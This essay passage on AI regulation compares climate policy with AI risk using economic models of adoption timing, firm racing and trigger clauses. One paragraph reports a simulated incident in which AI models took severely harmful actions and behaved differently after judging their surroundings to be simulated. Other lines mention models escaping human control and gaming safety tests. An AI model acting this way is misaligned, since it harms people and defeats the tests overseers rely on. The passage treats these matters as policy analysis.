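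The lack of agreement about AI risks weakens the case for early limits more than the case for early research and reporting. It may also matter less politically than it seems, because governments' legal duties on climate became weaker even after scientists reached a consensus.

### Economic models of when to restrict AI

Economists have adapted the 1990s debate about option value to AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it once

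yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lasting loss,

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. In their example *μ* starts at 20 percent, *λ* is 5 percent and *η* is one half, so the gain has to exceed 0.5 percent of the loss. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. After 20 such years *μ* is down to about 8 percent, and a gain of 0.2 percent of the loss is enough.

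Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. Under that assumption, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, finishing after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, or almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. A better technology justifies more caution because the damage grows with its abilities, while a short delay gives up only a small part of a very large future benefit. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

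Private firms would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a separate tax for each sector, but that requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler rule bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allows it in the others.

These timetables are not forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses little by waiting. By the model's formula, no sector adopts it for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case. More importantly, society in the model learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

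Energy Modeling Forum researchers and Ha-Duong and colleagues made a similar assumption about climate. In their models, governments learned the truth on a fixed date, regardless of how much they had emitted. That is reasonable for climate because scientists can study clouds and ancient ice without needing further emissions. Gans points out that it may be wrong for AI. If people discover harms only by using AI, slowing its use also slows the learning.

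A simple version of Gans's model has two periods. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and there is a 20 percent chance that it also does damage of 40 in each. If everyone uses it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful. The expected value of using it is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 per period. If people can stop after discovering harm, they gain 2 in the first period and an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second, for a total of 10. If they wait instead, they learn nothing and gain only 2. The other cases follow in the same way:

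| How people learn about the harm | Can they stop using AI? | Start at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Only through use | No | 4 | 2 |
| Through laboratory research | Yes | 10 | 8 |
| Through laboratory research | No | 4 | 8 |

Waiting is better only when adoption is irreversible and researchers can find the harm without widespread use, which is the case Acemoglu and Lensman studied. If adoption is irreversible but people can learn about the harm only through use, partial adoption is best. With these numbers, using AI in two thirds of cases at first is worth about 4.7, slightly more than using it everywhere from the start.

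The right choice therefore depends on the harm. Gans was mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Some of these are very hard to study in a laboratory because they depend on how millions of people react. Learning through use is much less attractive when the harm is a permanent loss of control, because people would discover the problem too late to fix it.

The 2026 break-ins fall between Gans's two cases. They were discovered through tests rather than ordinary use, but the most revealing tests had accidentally reached the real world. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The company was unsure whether this would hold in real situations, because the newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.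 Developers might learn more from a limited release to a few closely watched users than from a simulation, with less risk than a general release.

### A race that both firms want to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that compete to build AI. It starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was open to a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

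In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. As the leading firm advances, it adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it stops growing when both firms stop. A firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the added chance of disaster. For example, it continues if another month of development would raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk, but stops once the gain falls to 1 percent.

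If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the gain no longer justifies the risk. If they find out slowly enough, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. When each firm thinks its rival is probably reckless, both keep racing, even though both would prefer to stop together. Better monitoring usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can backfire at first, because each firm waits to see the other stop first.

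This differs from free-riding on climate, where a country prefers to keep emitting even if it knows all the others have stopped. The firms' race is easier to end, provided they can check on each other, so the model supports early work on inspection. The model assumes that both firms know how fast the risk is rising, which METR's review gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so even firms that stop on time by their own calculation could stop later than everyone else would want.

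### Rules for the wrong technology

The best argument against using climate policy as a guide is that governments in 1992 knew what they had to limit. They could count tonnes of CO2 and use physics to estimate how much warming those tonnes would cause. AI has no equivalent measure of risk. The usual substitute is the computing power a developer uses to train a model, which does not measure how dangerous the model is.

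There is also no settled theory that would supply a better measure. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on safety tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing the tests. A limit on test scores could therefore reward developers for improving scores without making their models safer.

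Early rules may also be designed for a technology that is about to change. SB 1047 and SB 53, for instance, relied on a count of training operations. But according to Kolt and colleagues, models released in 2024 and 2025 gained new abilities by doing more computation while answering questions, which that count leaves out. A limit on AI from 2023 might already miss part of the danger and burden harmless models, whereas a climate treaty from 1992 would still be limiting the right gas today.

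This objection is strong against fixed limits and much weaker against other early measures. A government doesn't need a theory of AI risk to hire experts, protect whistleblowers or require companies to report break-ins. Winter and Bullock recommend steps like these, along with definitions that officials can update without a new law. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, but that may be optimistic if governments also require tests before release, which they list as an option. Their approach also leaves the hardest decision for later, as the climate convention did.

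### Rules that expire, adapt or wait for a warning sign

Legislators can also plan for their own mistakes by having a rule expire on a set date unless they renew it, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary ban. This protects the public from a bad rule that nobody gets around to repealing. But people who want to keep a good rule then have to win the argument again, perhaps against a richer industry, and the rule may come up for renewal before the evidence is available.

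Regular reviews are more flexible. They give governments an opportunity to change a rule, but don't make them more willing to do so. Reviews helped members of the Montreal Protocol turn a partial cut in CFCs into a phase-out, while climate negotiators have struggled to tighten binding limits since Kyoto.

Many AI rules already allow for change. Kolt and colleagues found provisions for revision in the EU's AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI and two American frameworks, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. None of the four specifies what information would require a change. They do not think this omission is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every possibility tend to fail in complex systems. But the omission also leaves demands for more evidence open-ended, as Newsom's veto did.

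A trigger clause addresses that problem by stating the warning sign in advance, much like the blueprint Bommasani and colleagues proposed. For example, a law could require outside approval for further training once a model can do most of an AI researcher's job. This would cost companies almost nothing if AI never became that capable. A similar clause might have strengthened the climate convention, although some governments would probably have refused to sign.

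Anthropic already has a warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, but whether a model has crossed it can depend on who is judging. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to do so, but a legal trigger would need an outside body to decide when a model has crossed it.

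A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year and regulators need six months to confirm a warning and act on it, developers will be using twice as much by then. The warning sign would have to appear well before the danger, and regulators would need the staff and access to notice it.
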